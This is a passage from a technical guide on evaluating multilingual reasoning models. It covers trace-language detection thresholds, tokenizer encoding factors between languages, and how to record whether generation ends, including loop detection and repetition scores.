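| Ahuja and colleagues | Whole trace | fastText | Share of traces labelled as the target language |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whole trace | langdetect | Pass if the program reports only the target language |
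| Li and colleagues | Up to 60 sentence-like segments | langid | Pass if at least half are in the target language |
| Barua and colleagues | 128-character chunk | Script or Lingua | Pass if at least 90% are in the target language |
| Jinnai | Whole trace | Script | Pass if there is at least one hiragana character |

The threshold can matter as much as the model. If every trace from a model is 75% Korean, its adherence is 100% with a threshold of one half and 0% with a threshold of 90%. Either number alone would give a reader a very wrong idea of the model. The lower threshold might suit someone who wants to know the main language of the trace. The higher one is closer to what a user needs if they can't read English, though the other 10% of a long trace could still include the step they are looking for.

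The single-language rule is strict, but its application depends on which languages the program detects. Langdetect would probably report the English in the invented trace, where it makes up a quarter of the prose, but might miss one English sentence in a long Korean trace.

Labelling whole traces works well when the differences between models are large. Ahuja and colleagues wrote their prompts in English and asked the models to reason in another language. For Korean, Target Language Consistency was 99.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.9% for QwQ, an older Qwen reasoning model, and no reasonable change of threshold would reverse that order. A larger Qwen3 model's score of 57.4% is harder to interpret. The model may have written some traces entirely in Korean and others entirely in English, or it may have mixed the two in most of them. A Korean user would experience these cases quite differently, but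 a single label per trace can't distinguish them. Reporting how the share of Korean in each trace is distributed would distinguish them and let readers apply their own threshold.

### When one character is enough

Jinnai's rule uses the lowest possible threshold, at least one hiragana character in a trace. Jinnai trained a model called CAT-Thinking to reason in Japanese and compared it with Qwen-3 and Swallow, a version of Qwen-3 further trained on Japanese text. The paper describes both comparison models as reasoning in English. The table gives the percentage of each model's traces that met the threshold.

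| Test | CAT-Thinking | Swallow | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests in English | 100% | 0% on four, 25% on HumanEval | 0% |
| PolyMath in Japanese | 100% | 53% | 33% |
| JHumanEval (programming, in Japanese) | 100% | 61% | 43% |
| GPQA in Japanese | 100% | 73% | 34% |

Between 33% and 43% of Qwen-3's traces on the Japanese tests count as Japanese. If the model is reasoning in English, one explanation is that the traces quote the question. On a Japanese version of the apple problem, the model might write, "The question says 「いくつ残りますか」, so I need to find how many are left." The reasoning is in English, but the trace counts as Japanese because the quotation contains hiragana.

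The results fit this explanation, since Qwen-3 scored 0% on the English tests, where there was no Japanese to quote. But they also fit a model that reasons in Japanese on about a third of Japanese problems and never on English ones. Checking for the presence of one Japanese character can't distinguish between these explanations. Jinnai interprets the figures as mixed behaviour rather than consistent Japanese reasoning.

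For Swallow, at least, quoting can't explain all the Japanese. A quarter of its traces on HumanEval contained hiragana, although the instructions in that test are entirely in English. A third way Japanese may get into an English trace is that the model drafts part of its reply there. When Jinnai tried to train Qwen-3 directly to reason in Japanese, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 training steps, and it appeared only when the task asked for Japanese output, such as an explanation in Japanese.

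An evaluator can test the quoting explanation by removing every phrase in the trace that also appears in the prompt, then scoring what is left. Suppose an English trace has 540 English tokens and 60 Japanese ones, all copied from the question. It passes the hiragana rule, but its Japanese share is 10%, or 0% without the quotations. A trace written in Japanese would keep most of its Japanese text. This method won't catch a paraphrase of the question or a draft of the answer, so someone should still read a few of the traces that remain.

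CAT-Thinking's 100% is also weak evidence on its own, since a model that wrote one Japanese word per trace would get the same score. Jinnai gives better evidence by including examples of its reasoning, which are fully in Japanese. The rule is most useful for identifying traces that aren't in Japanese, because a trace of more than a few words with no hiragana almost certainly isn't.

### Where the language changes

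Two traces with the same share of Korean can be very different to read. In one, the model writes in Korean throughout, with English terms here and there. In the other, it sets up the problem in Korean, then switches to English and never switches back. A Korean speaker could probably follow the first trace to the end but would lose the second at the switch, possibly just before the step that decides the answer.

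Barua and colleagues saw the second pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training on mathematical text, after fine-tuning it on English reasoning traces. With a forced opening in the target language, only 34.0% of its French traces, 29.3% of Afrikaans and 34.0% of Swahili passed the 90% threshold. The model typically wrote a few coherent sentences in the requested language and then continued in English, so someone checking only the first lines would have thought the forced opening had worked.

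The model got 15.6% of the French problems right when it switched to English partway through its reasoning, compared with 38.0% when it reasoned in English from the start. It may have been more likely to switch on problems it found difficult, which could explain part of the gap.

To track the language through the whole trace, Bajpai and Chakraborty used langid to label the language of each 32-token window, divided the trace into 20 equal parts and recorded the most common language in each part. The two DeepSeek models they tested often began in the requested language and switched to English partway through. This happened more in Vietnamese and Tagalog than in Italian, German and Portuguese, and much more with the Llama-based model than with the Qwen-based one.

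In a trace of 10,000 tokens, each of the 20 parts is about 500 tokens long, so a 200-token passage in English can disappear from the summary. Keeping the label of every window avoids this. The evaluator can then report where the first lasting switch happens and the share for the whole trace.

Position also matters when the evaluator labels only a sample of the trace. For long traces, Li and colleagues labelled 60 segments spread evenly from beginning to end. If they had labelled only the first 60, a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have scored much better than its full traces warranted.

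### When a mixed trace is what the developer wanted

A low target-language share is a defect only if the model was supposed to write mostly in that language. For the English-Korean models in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, the developers kept a training trace only if 5% to 20% of its characters were Korean. The invented trace has three times as many Korean tokens as English ones, so it would almost certainly have exceeded the 20% limit.

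They had good reason to want this mixture. They trained two small models on English, Korean and mixed traces, and tested each version on three benchmarks. The mixed version did best in five of the six comparisons. On translated mathematics problems, for example, the smaller model scored 55.8 with mixed traces, 48.1 with English ones and 25.6 with Korean ones. The exception was the larger model on the same problems, which scored 60.5 with English traces and 57.4 with mixed ones.

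These models would fail a test of Korean reasoning under most of the rules above, and a Korean speaker who can't read English would have good reason to agree. But a developer who wants to know whether the training worked needs a target range for the share of Korean, not a minimum, and has to check which words are in Korean. A trace could be 15% Korean because it kept the important terms from the question, or because it opened with a Korean paragraph and then translated everything into English.

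## Comparing token counts between languages

Some languages need more tokens than others to express the same content, so a Russian trace with more tokens than an English one doesn't necessarily contain more reasoning.

### The same sentence in two languages

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by running a program over a large sample of text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. Given only "she shakes shoes", it first merges "s" and "h", then joins "sh" to the space before it, then merges "e" and "s". After these three merges, the 16 characters (counting spaces) become nine tokens.

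If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while words from languages with little text in the sample remain split into several tokens. In a script that the vocabulary barely covers, a token can be a single byte, which is only part of a character.

Here is an invented split of the last line of the apple problem:

| Language | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| English | Seven · apples · are · left · . | 5 |
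| Russian | Ост · алось · семь · яб · лок · . | 6 |

The encoding factor is the number of tokens a piece of content takes in one language divided by the number it takes in English. In this example it is 6/5 = 1.2. The two sentences mean the same thing, so the extra token adds no reasoning.

The ratio between two languages' token counts can change with the tokenizer, even when the text stays the same. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) ran nine tokenizers on 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations. The Hindi sentences took 4.78 times as many tokens as the English ones with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's. The ratio fell because GPT-4o's tokenizer used about two thirds fewer tokens for the Hindi, while the English count barely changed.

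### Measuring the encoding factor

To measure the factor, an evaluator needs parallel text, meaning the same content in both languages. The evaluator runs both versions through the tokenizer of the model under test, leaves out special tokens, adds up each side and divides:

encoding factor = total tokens in the target language / total tokens in English

The ratio of total token counts can differ from the average of the ratios for individual sentences. Suppose one sentence takes 4 tokens in English and 12 in Hindi, and another takes 40 and 60. The two ratios, 3 and 1.5, average 2.25, but the Hindi text as a whole is only 72/44 = 1.64 times as long. The ratio of totals should be used to convert the length of a long trace. On FLORES-200 the choice makes little difference. Churchill and Skiena average the ratios of individual sentences and get 1.59 for Hindi with GPT-4o's tokenizer, while Arimbur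 and colleagues get 1.57 from totals.

Many studies report tokens per word instead. Comparing that number between languages does not give the encoding factor, because languages differ in how many words they need to say the same thing. The Russian apple sentence has three words and the English one has four, so they take 2.0 and 1.25 tokens per word, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.2. The difference can also be large in practice. Somide (2026) uses tokens per word in *The African Language Tax* and reports a ratio of 7.36 for Amharic with the tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share. Churchill and Skiena compare whole sentences from essentially the same collection and get 5.91.

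The parallel text should also resemble the traces. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), an audit of programming explanations, notes that technical vocabulary often behaves differently from ordinary conversation. Formulas, for example, take the same number of tokens whatever language surrounds them. Suppose an English trace has 2,000 tokens of formulas and 2,000 of prose, and the factor for prose is 1.6. An exact translation would have 2,000 + 3,200 = 5,200 tokens, so the factor for the whole trace is 1.3. Dividing all 5,200 tokens by 1.6 gives 3,250, which makes the translation look 19% shorter than the 4,000-token original. The evaluator can avoid this error by applying the factor only to the prose.

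One measurement of tokens per word is enough for all models that share a tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters used 3.902 and 3.894 tokens per word.

Comparisons between tokenizers need more care, because a low factor can mean that a tokenizer uses many tokens for English. Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, has a factor of only 1.07 for Marathi, but it needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does. The factor of 1.07 is right for comparing languages within Sarvam-1. For comparing Sarvam-1 with other models, it is better to divide its Marathi count by GPT-4o's English count, which gives 1.25.

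### How large the factor can be

Li and colleagues measured the factor on their own parallel prompts. With Qwen3's tokenizer, it ranged from 1.003 for Chinese to 1.314 for Russian, and their other results imply about 1.2 for Spanish, French and Arabic.

Many languages fare much worse. Petrov and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023, in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, cite them for differences of more than 15 times between some pairs of languages. The measurements by Arimbur and colleagues, from November 2026, show that newer tokenizers have reduced the problem unevenly:

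| Language | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.43 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Telugu | 7.02 | 3.77 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Odia | 9.73 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 8.93 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.94 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

GPT-4o has a lower factor than Qwen2.5 for 24 of the 25 combinations of language and script in the full set, but a much higher one for Santali. Models also differ in Greek, where Qwen3 needs 5.73 tokens per word and the other models in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) need between 2.3 and 3.0. An evaluator therefore can't use a factor measured on another model. Script isn't the only cause of higher token counts, since Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still takes nearly twice as many tokens as English.

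These gaps are partly a design choice. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes a method that picks merges to help whichever language the tokenizer currently compresses worst. In tests on 22 languages, the method made almost no measurable difference to accuracy.

A high factor also inflates target-language shares. With Qwen2.5's factor of 7.02, a trace with one eighth of its content in Telugu and the rest in English has about as many Telugu tokens as English ones, so its Telugu share is about 50%. Dividing the Telugu tokens by 7.02 before calculating the share corrects this. A high factor also reduces how much content fits under a token cap. The 24,576-token cap that Li and colleagues used fits only as much content in Telugu as about 3,500 tokens would in English.

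### Correcting a comparison of lengths

Suppose a model reasons in the language of each problem, and averages 9,000 tokens on Russian problems and 7,500 on the same problems in English. The user pays for 20% more tokens in Russian. The Russian text would take roughly 6,850 tokens in English (9,000 divided by 1.314), so the Russian traces contain about 9% less text than the English ones.

The correction is valid only for Russian text. If the model had reasoned in English on the Russian problems, dividing by 1.314 would have made those traces look 24% shorter than they were. Li and colleagues therefore left English traces unadjusted. For a mixed trace, an evaluator can divide only the Russian token count.

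Another option is to translate the traces into English and count the tokens again, as Ahuja and colleagues did using GPT-4o. Across four sets of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 used 43.9% fewer tokens when asked to reason in Korean than in English, 29.9% fewer in Spanish and 7.7% fewer in Hindi. After translation, these traces were still shorter than its English traces, so the tokenizer can't explain the whole difference. However, GPT-4o may have removed some repetition as it translated, which would exaggerate the remaining difference.

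### Averaging over traces or over tokens

An evaluator who has counted the tokens in each trace can combine the counts in two ways. They can pool the traces, adding up all the tokens and calculating a language's share from the totals, or they can calculate the share for each trace and then average the shares.

Suppose nine traces are entirely in English and each is 1,000 tokens long, while the tenth is entirely in the target language and repeats itself until it reaches 24,000 tokens.

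- Pooled share: 24,000 / 33,000 = 73%
- Average over traces: (9 × 0% + 1 × 100%) / 10 = 10%

Someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the model mostly reasons in the target language, although only one trace in ten does, and that one is a useless loop. If the loop were in English and the other nine traces in the target language, the pooled figure would be 27%, whereas the share of traces would be 90%.

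The average over traces better predicts what a user will get from a single response, so it should normally be the main result. The pooled share suits questions about the tokens themselves, such as how much of the bill went on Korean text or how much English a reviewer would have to read. Both are easy to publish, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the longest traces.

### Four ways to count the tokens in a solution

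Length also matters when an evaluator asks how efficiently a model solves problems in each language. Li and colleagues measure this as the number of delivered solutions (correct, in the target language and properly ended) per 1,000 tokens. The tokens can be raw, or adjusted by dividing them by the encoding factor. The count can cover all attempts or only the delivered solutions. Each combination answers a different question:

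| | All attempts | Delivered solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens | How many tokens does a user pay for per solution, including failures? | How many tokens does a successful solution take? |
| Adjusted tokens | How much text does the model write per solution, including failures? | How much text does a successful solution contain? |

The two columns differ by the token yield, which is the share of all generated tokens that end up inside a delivered solution:

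all-attempt efficiency = efficiency on delivered solutions × token yield

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at Russian problems, all with Russian traces. It delivers six solutions using 1,000 tokens each and fails four times using 3,500 tokens each, for a total of 20,000 tokens. Its efficiency on delivered solutions is 1 solution per 1,000 tokens. Its yield, the share of tokens that went to delivered solutions, is 6,000/20,000 = 30%, so its efficiency across all attempts is 0.3 solutions per 1,000 tokens. Multiplying the two efficiencies by 1.314 to adjust them gives 1.314 and 0.394, but the yield stays at 30%.

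Here are the results for Qwen3-4B in Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian. Every figure is a percentage of the same checkpoint's result in English.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | All attempts, adjusted | All attempts, raw | Delivered only, adjusted | Delivered only, raw | Token yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 47% | 41% | – | – | 34% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 73% | 62% | 110% | 94% | 67% |
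| Final, after reinforcement learning | 102% | 87% | 117% | 100% | 88% |

The final checkpoint is slightly more efficient in the other languages than in English by the adjusted all-attempt figure (102%), but clearly less efficient by the raw figure (87%). The raw figure is the relevant one for a user who pays by the token, and it means that each solution costs about 15% more than in English. The adjusted figure shows that the model doesn't write more text per solution in the other languages.

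The delivered-only columns show where the extra cost comes from. Successful solutions in the other languages contain less text than English ones, and this roughly cancels out the higher encoding factors, so the raw figure is 100%. The remaining difference comes from the yield, because the model spends a larger share of its tokens on failed attempts. (Multiplying 117% by 88% gives 103% instead of 102%, mainly because Li and colleagues average efficiency over the five languages but pool the yield.)

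The figures behind these averages vary widely by language. For the final checkpoint, the raw all-attempt figure is 99% for Chinese and 74% for Arabic. The released model's 47% is an average of 109% for Chinese, 128% for Russian and zero for the other three languages. A language can also reach parity with English when the English result is itself poor. Only 39.8% of the final checkpoint's English tokens were inside delivered solutions, down from 59.7% for the released model.

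Comparisons of the length of successful solutions should match them by problem, because a model may solve different problems in each language. When Li and colleagues compared successful solutions to the same problems, the non-English ones took 1.02 to 1.14 times as many adjusted tokens as the English ones. Without this matching, successful solutions after supervised fine-tuning appear shorter in the other languages than in English, based on the adjusted figure of 110%. The likely reason is that the model failed more often on hard problems in those languages, so a higher share of its successful solutions were short ones to easy problems.

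### What a token total can support

A raw token total is good evidence of cost, because providers charge by the token. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia, if the factors from FLORES-200 also hold for customer chats. The raw total is also a reasonable guide to waiting time. An adjusted total instead estimates the volume of text.

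A token count doesn't measure the depth or quality of the reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B used 24,576 tokens on an Arabic problem about glasses of orange juice, repeated one sentence 442 times and never gave an answer. The final checkpoint solved the same problem in 880 tokens.

Low token counts can also mislead. In tests by Ahuja and colleagues, QwQ used 90.1% fewer tokens when they asked it to use Korean than when they asked it to use English. But it rarely reasoned in Korean, so the difference is not evidence that reasoning in Korean saves tokens.

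A strong correlation between token counts and accuracy may have little to do with reasoning. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on English traces and, separately, on translated ones, then compared accuracy with response length across ten languages. The correlations were −0.824 and −0.915 when they measured length in tokens, but only −0.155 and −0.355 when they measured it in bytes. Much of the correlation with token counts probably arose because the tokenizer uses the most tokens for the languages in which the model is weakest, not because long reasoning leads to wrong answers. Bytes aren't a neutral measure either, since a Thai or Telugu character takes three bytes and an ordinary English letter takes one.

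It's also unclear whether splitting text into more tokens makes a model less accurate. Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on five subjects in African languages, and accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject. Only 12 of these results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and none of the 12 was for GPT-4o. They also warn that languages with more tokens per word tend to have less training data, which could explain the lower accuracy. Somide found almost no correlation between tokens per word and accuracy for GPT-4o across 15 African languages (0.039). The model averaged 59.3% in Amharic, which had by far the most tokens per word relative to English, and only 37.0% in Wolof, which had among the fewest.

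## Recording whether and how generation ends

A response that is exactly as long as the token cap has almost certainly run into it, but the token count says little about how shorter responses ended. A report may give a single "completion rate", although at least five different events can happen in a response:

1. The closing think tag appears.
2. An answer appears.
3. The model produces its end-of-sequence token.
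4. Generation reaches the token cap.
5. The text loops.

These events combine in many ways. Here are seven invented responses to the apple problem:

| What the model does | Closing tag | Answer | End token | Cap | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and stops | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Repeats "let me check again" up to the cap | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tries new approaches up to the cap | No | No | No | Yes | No |
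| Closes the trace, then runs out of room while explaining | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Repeats a sentence 25 times, recovers and answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stops in the middle of the trace | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Closes the trace and stops without replying | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Four of the seven responses have a closing tag and four have a normal stop, but only three have both, and one of those contains no answer. An evaluator who saves all five columns can calculate any of the usual rates later, but can't recover the columns from a rate alone.

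### What the serving software reports

The software that runs a model usually reports why generation ended. OpenAI uses "length" when a response reaches the maximum number of tokens, and "stop" when the model reaches a natural stopping point or the text matches a stop sequence. A stop sequence, or stop string, is text the developer chooses that ends generation wherever it appears. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* describes a "STOP" value that also covers both natural stopping points and stop sequences.

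Evaluators sometimes set a stop string such as "Question:" to keep a model from inventing another question after its answer. If an English trace restates the problem as "Question: how many apples are left?", generation ends there. A Korean trace that uses "문제:" instead continues. The log records "stop" for both responses, but the English ones get worse scores because of the stop string rather than the model.

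vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, has a second field that helps with this. It contains the stop string or the ID of the stop token that ended the response, and is empty if the response ended for any other reason, including the end-of-sequence token. The evaluator needs both fields, because a response that reached the cap also leaves the second one empty:

| Finish reason | Stop reason | What happened |
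|---|---|---|
| stop | empty | The model produced its end-of-sequence token |
| stop | "Question:" | A stop string ended the response |
| stop | a token ID | A token on the list of stop tokens ended the response |
| length | empty | The response reached the cap |

Some models have more than one token that can end a response, such as one for the end of a conversational turn and another for the end of a document. If one of these is on the list of stop tokens, its ID appears in the stop reason, and a script that accepts only an empty field will fail to count a normal stop. If the software doesn't recognise the token as an end token, generation continues past it. The model may then generate a new user message and answer that too, possibly until it reaches the cap. Checking the last token of each response against all the model's end tokens finds the normal stops that the script missed, and searching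 for end tokens earlier in the response finds cases where generation continued too long.

Besides stopping normally or hitting the cap, a response can end because a filter intervened or the connection dropped. Neither should count as the model failing to stop. OpenAI has a separate finish reason for responses from which a filter removed content, and Google Cloud has finish reasons for possible safety and copyright violations. OpenAI leaves the finish reason blank while it is still streaming a response, so a blank in the saved record may mean the connection dropped.

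A missing closing tag is also ambiguous. The model may not have finished its trace, it may have answered without opening one, or the software may have deleted the tag when converting the tokens to text. If a response stopped normally but has no closing tag, a person should look at it before a script labels it.

### Three definitions of failure

The simplest definition uses only the closing tag. 水木, 藤井 and colleagues (2026), the team behind the Swallow models, use it in *蒸留による日英推論型大規模言語モデル構築戦略の探索*, a study of how to train models to reason on Japanese and English questions. Their "reasoning failure rate" is the share of questions on which the model does not close its reasoning trace within 32,768 tokens.

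Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, count an overflow only when a response reaches 32,000 tokens without a closing tag, which leaves no room for an answer. A response that stops mid-trace before that limit fails by the Swallow team's definition but isn't an overflow.

Li and colleagues ignore the tag. A response terminates normally under their rule if it stays below the cap and its repetition score is at most 0.85. To get the score, they compress the text with zlib, a standard compression program that replaces repeated passages with short references to an earlier copy:

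repetition score = 1 − compressed size / original size

If 10,000 bytes of text shrink to 3,500, the score is 0.65 and the response passes. If they shrink to 1,000, the score is 0.90 and the response fails.

Three of the seven invented responses are failures under the Swallow team's definition, two under the overflow definition, and four under the rule with the repetition score (assuming that 25 repeats push the score above 0.85). A report could give any of these figures as the share of responses that "did not finish".

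The largest disagreement is over models that loop and then recover. On the orange-juice problem, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B wrote a French trace that repeated one long passage 25 times, then stopped by itself after 12,568 tokens with the correct answer. Li and colleagues count this as a termination failure because its repetition score was 0.87. A user would have received a correct solution in French, but one more than 13 times as long as the final checkpoint's 929 tokens. It makes sense to record that as a problem, but the failure rate is then not the share of users who got no answer.

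### Detecting a loop

Researchers test for loops in several ways, and each test misses some loops. Twist and colleagues use a program that takes the last 64 characters of the trace, finds the nearest earlier copy, and follows the repeating pattern backwards. It reports a loop if the repeated region covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles.

They ran seven small open-weight models on six sets of programming tasks, and 94% of the overflows contained a loop. For most models the figure was between 85% and 100%, but for OLMo3-7B it was 62%. Of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer, 99% had no detected loop, which is good evidence that a long trace isn't necessarily broken. However, the method would rarely find a loop that the model had escaped, because the trace would no longer end in repeated text. It would probably have missed the loop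 in the French trace.

The 2,000-character minimum would also be stricter for some languages than others. By Qwen's rule of thumb, 2,000 characters are about 570 tokens of English but about 1,200 tokens of Chinese, so a Chinese loop would have to run for roughly twice as many tokens before the program reported it.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appears at least 20 times anywhere in it. Their test can therefore find loops that the model later escaped.

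*Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) measures the amount of repetition without setting a threshold. Its score is the number of repeat occurrences of 4-grams divided by the total number of 4-grams. If a model writes "let me check again" three times in a row, those 12 words contain nine 4-grams. Four are distinct and five are repeats, so the score is 5/9, or 0.56.

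They found that this score rises with the average length of a model's traces. This is partly because a longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase, so they calculated the score in windows of 1,024 tokens and averaged the results. A loop also makes a trace longer, because it can run to the cap, so the correlation doesn't show that long reasoning causes repetition. The windowed score can also miss loops in which the repeated passage is longer than the window. If a model restarts the same 1,500-token argument over and over, no window contains two copies of it.

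The highest scores came from Qwen3.5-4B when Mofakhami and colleagues started its traces in the language of the prompt. On non-English writing tasks, 93.3% of the traces were in that language, but the repetition score was above 0.4, and above 0.6 on a test of following detailed instructions. The researchers read some of the traces and confirmed that many were stuck in loops.

None of these tests is reliable when a model keeps returning to similar points without repeating itself word for word. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistent looping, in which a model repeats identical text and never ends naturally, from excessive reflection, in which it keeps returning to similar points without making progress.

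The model card for CyberAgent's *CAT Thinking 8B*, which was trained to reason in Japanese, includes an example where the model repeats itself but still finishes. Asked to work out how many containers of cars arrived at a port, the model gets the right answer, 4, within a few sentences. It then spends most of the trace on whether to write only the boxed number or add some words in Japanese, changing the wording slightly each time, before answering. According to the card, the model "often gets stuck in repetition", especially when instructions are confusing.

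### More loops after multilingual fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on traces in six languages made Qwen3-4B reason in the language of the problem, but it also made the model fail to end its output much more often in languages other than English. Averaged over those five languages, the rate of termination failures rose from 4.7% to 21.1%, while in English it fell from 6.8% to 3.2%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 5.8% to 18.2% in the other languages and fell in English.

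Li and colleagues separate loops from responses that reached the cap without looping. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with changes in percentage points. The last column is for a version they fine-tuned only on English traces.

| Language of the problem | Failures before | Failures after | Change in loops | Change in loops, English-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.8% | 3.2% | +0.2 | +0.3 |
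| Chinese | 3.4% | 20.8% | +17.5 | +8.0 |
| Spanish | 4.7% | 12.3% | +6.2 | +0.1 |
| French | 2.7% | 13.0% | +8.8 | +0.8 |
| Arabic | 3.8% | 31.7% | +25.9 | 0.0 |
| Russian | 8.8% | 27.6% | +17.3 | +14.9 |

Failures rose by an average of 16.4 points outside English, and loops account for about 15 of those points. The model can't simply have copied the loops from its training data, because the researchers had discarded any translated trace that zlib compressed by more than 70%.

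The last column suggests that the loops depend more on the language of the trace than on the language of the problem. The version trained only on English still reasoned in Chinese and Russian on problems in those languages, and its loops increased there. On Spanish, French and Arabic problems it reasoned in English, and its loops hardly changed. The two versions also differ in the amount of training data, so the comparison isn't clean, but the zero for Arabic would be hard to explain if Arabic problems alone were enough to cause loops.

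The three largest increases are in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, which could be due to a flaw in the repetition score. Zlib works on bytes, and a letter in Arabic or Russian takes two bytes. The first is nearly always one of a few values, so the text compresses well even if it never repeats itself. On the orange-juice problem, the final checkpoint's Arabic solution scored 0.72 and its French one 0.60, although they were about equally long and both were correct.

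This probably explains only a small part of the rise. Before fine-tuning, the model already wrote Chinese traces, and its responses to Chinese problems averaged 8,127 tokens, but only 0.9% of them counted as loops under the rule. Arabic has no such baseline because the released model answered Arabic problems in English. An evaluator can reduce the risk by setting a separate threshold for each language, based on traces that a reader has confirmed to be loop-free.

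Li and colleagues also asked another model to reclassify 170 failures as loops or ordinary cap hits. It agreed with their labels 89.4% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.519 out of a maximum of 1. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement, probably because one label was much more common than the other. The overall rise in failures is therefore more certain than the exact split between loops and cap hits.

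Reinforcement learning later cut the failure rate outside English to 0.5%, but the share of delivered solutions stayed at about 60%. Wrong answers in the requested language rose from 18% to 39% of responses, so in effect the loops became finished wrong answers. These answers use far fewer tokens than the loops, which use all 24,576, and a user can check them or try again. But they can also mislead someone, which an endless loop is unlikely to do.

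### Japanese questions after training on English traces

The Swallow team's results also differ sharply by language, in this case the language of the question. The team fine-tuned ten versions of a model based on Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different set of examples from stronger models. Every reasoning trace in the training data was in English. The table gives the share of questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, on which the trace never closed.

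| Run | Training data | Japanese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 English science, mathematics and programming examples, averaging 2,300 tokens | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 500,000 examples of the same kind, averaging 9,300 tokens | 67.2% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 1.5 million examples like those in run 4 | 81.5% | 11.2% |
| 5 | Run 4 plus 100,000 Japanese chats with reasoning | 16.3% | 9.6% |
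| 6 | Run 4 plus 100,000 English chats with reasoning | 19.4% | 28.9% |
| 7 | Run 4 plus 100,000 Japanese chats without reasoning | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The Japanese GPQA set has 448 questions, while the English one is a subset of 198. The team also used two general-knowledge tests of almost equal size, with 11,759 questions in Japanese and 12,032 in English. On those tests, 61.0% of run 3's Japanese traces and 2.7% of its English ones were unclosed, so the smaller English GPQA set can't be the main reason for the gap.

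With the extra data, run 3 had an accuracy of 63.2% on AIME problems in English, compared with 50.5% for run 4. On the Japanese GPQA questions, its accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 31.7% for run 4, and barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Testing only in English would have made the extra data look like a clear improvement.

Run 7 has the lowest failure rate in the table, but it is not the best model. Its rate was zero on every Japanese test except a chat benchmark because it had learned from the added chats to answer Japanese questions without reasoning at length, and a response with no trace can't contain an unfinished one. On a set of Japanese mathematics problems, run 7 scored 68.6%, while run 5 scored 81.2% and the original model, before this fine-tuning, scored 75.8%. Reports therefore need to give the failure rate alongside the share of responses that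 contain a trace, and preferably the typical trace length.

Adding English chats reduced the failures on Japanese questions almost as much as adding Japanese ones, so the model didn't need Japanese examples to finish more often. The chat data may have helped because its traces were shorter or because it was more varied. Length does seem to matter, since across nine of the runs, failures on most of the English tests rose with the length of the training examples. Run 9 used the same teacher model as run 1 but let it reason for longer, and the failure rate on the English GPQA questions was 51.0%, compared with 3.8% in run 1.

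### Why models get stuck

Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to errors in what a model has learned. One clue is that a model trained to imitate a stronger one can loop far more than its teacher. When the software always chose the most likely next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. If the smaller model had imitated its teacher perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely.

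They describe two ways in which such errors can produce a loop. In the first, the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a step that goes back is easy. Suppose that at some point in the training traces, the next step is a real advance 70% of the time and a restatement of an earlier fact 30% of the time. The right advance depends on the problem, and the model can't tell which of five possible advances is correct. It then divides the 70% among them:

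- each possible advance: 0.70 / 5 = 0.14
- restating the earlier fact: 0.30

Restating the fact is now the most likely single step, even though the training traces usually moved forward. A model that always takes the most likely step restates the fact, ends up at much the same point, and restates it again.

In the second, the model does move forward but keeps making the same mistake. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. Each time a model writes a phrase, it also becomes more likely to write it again.

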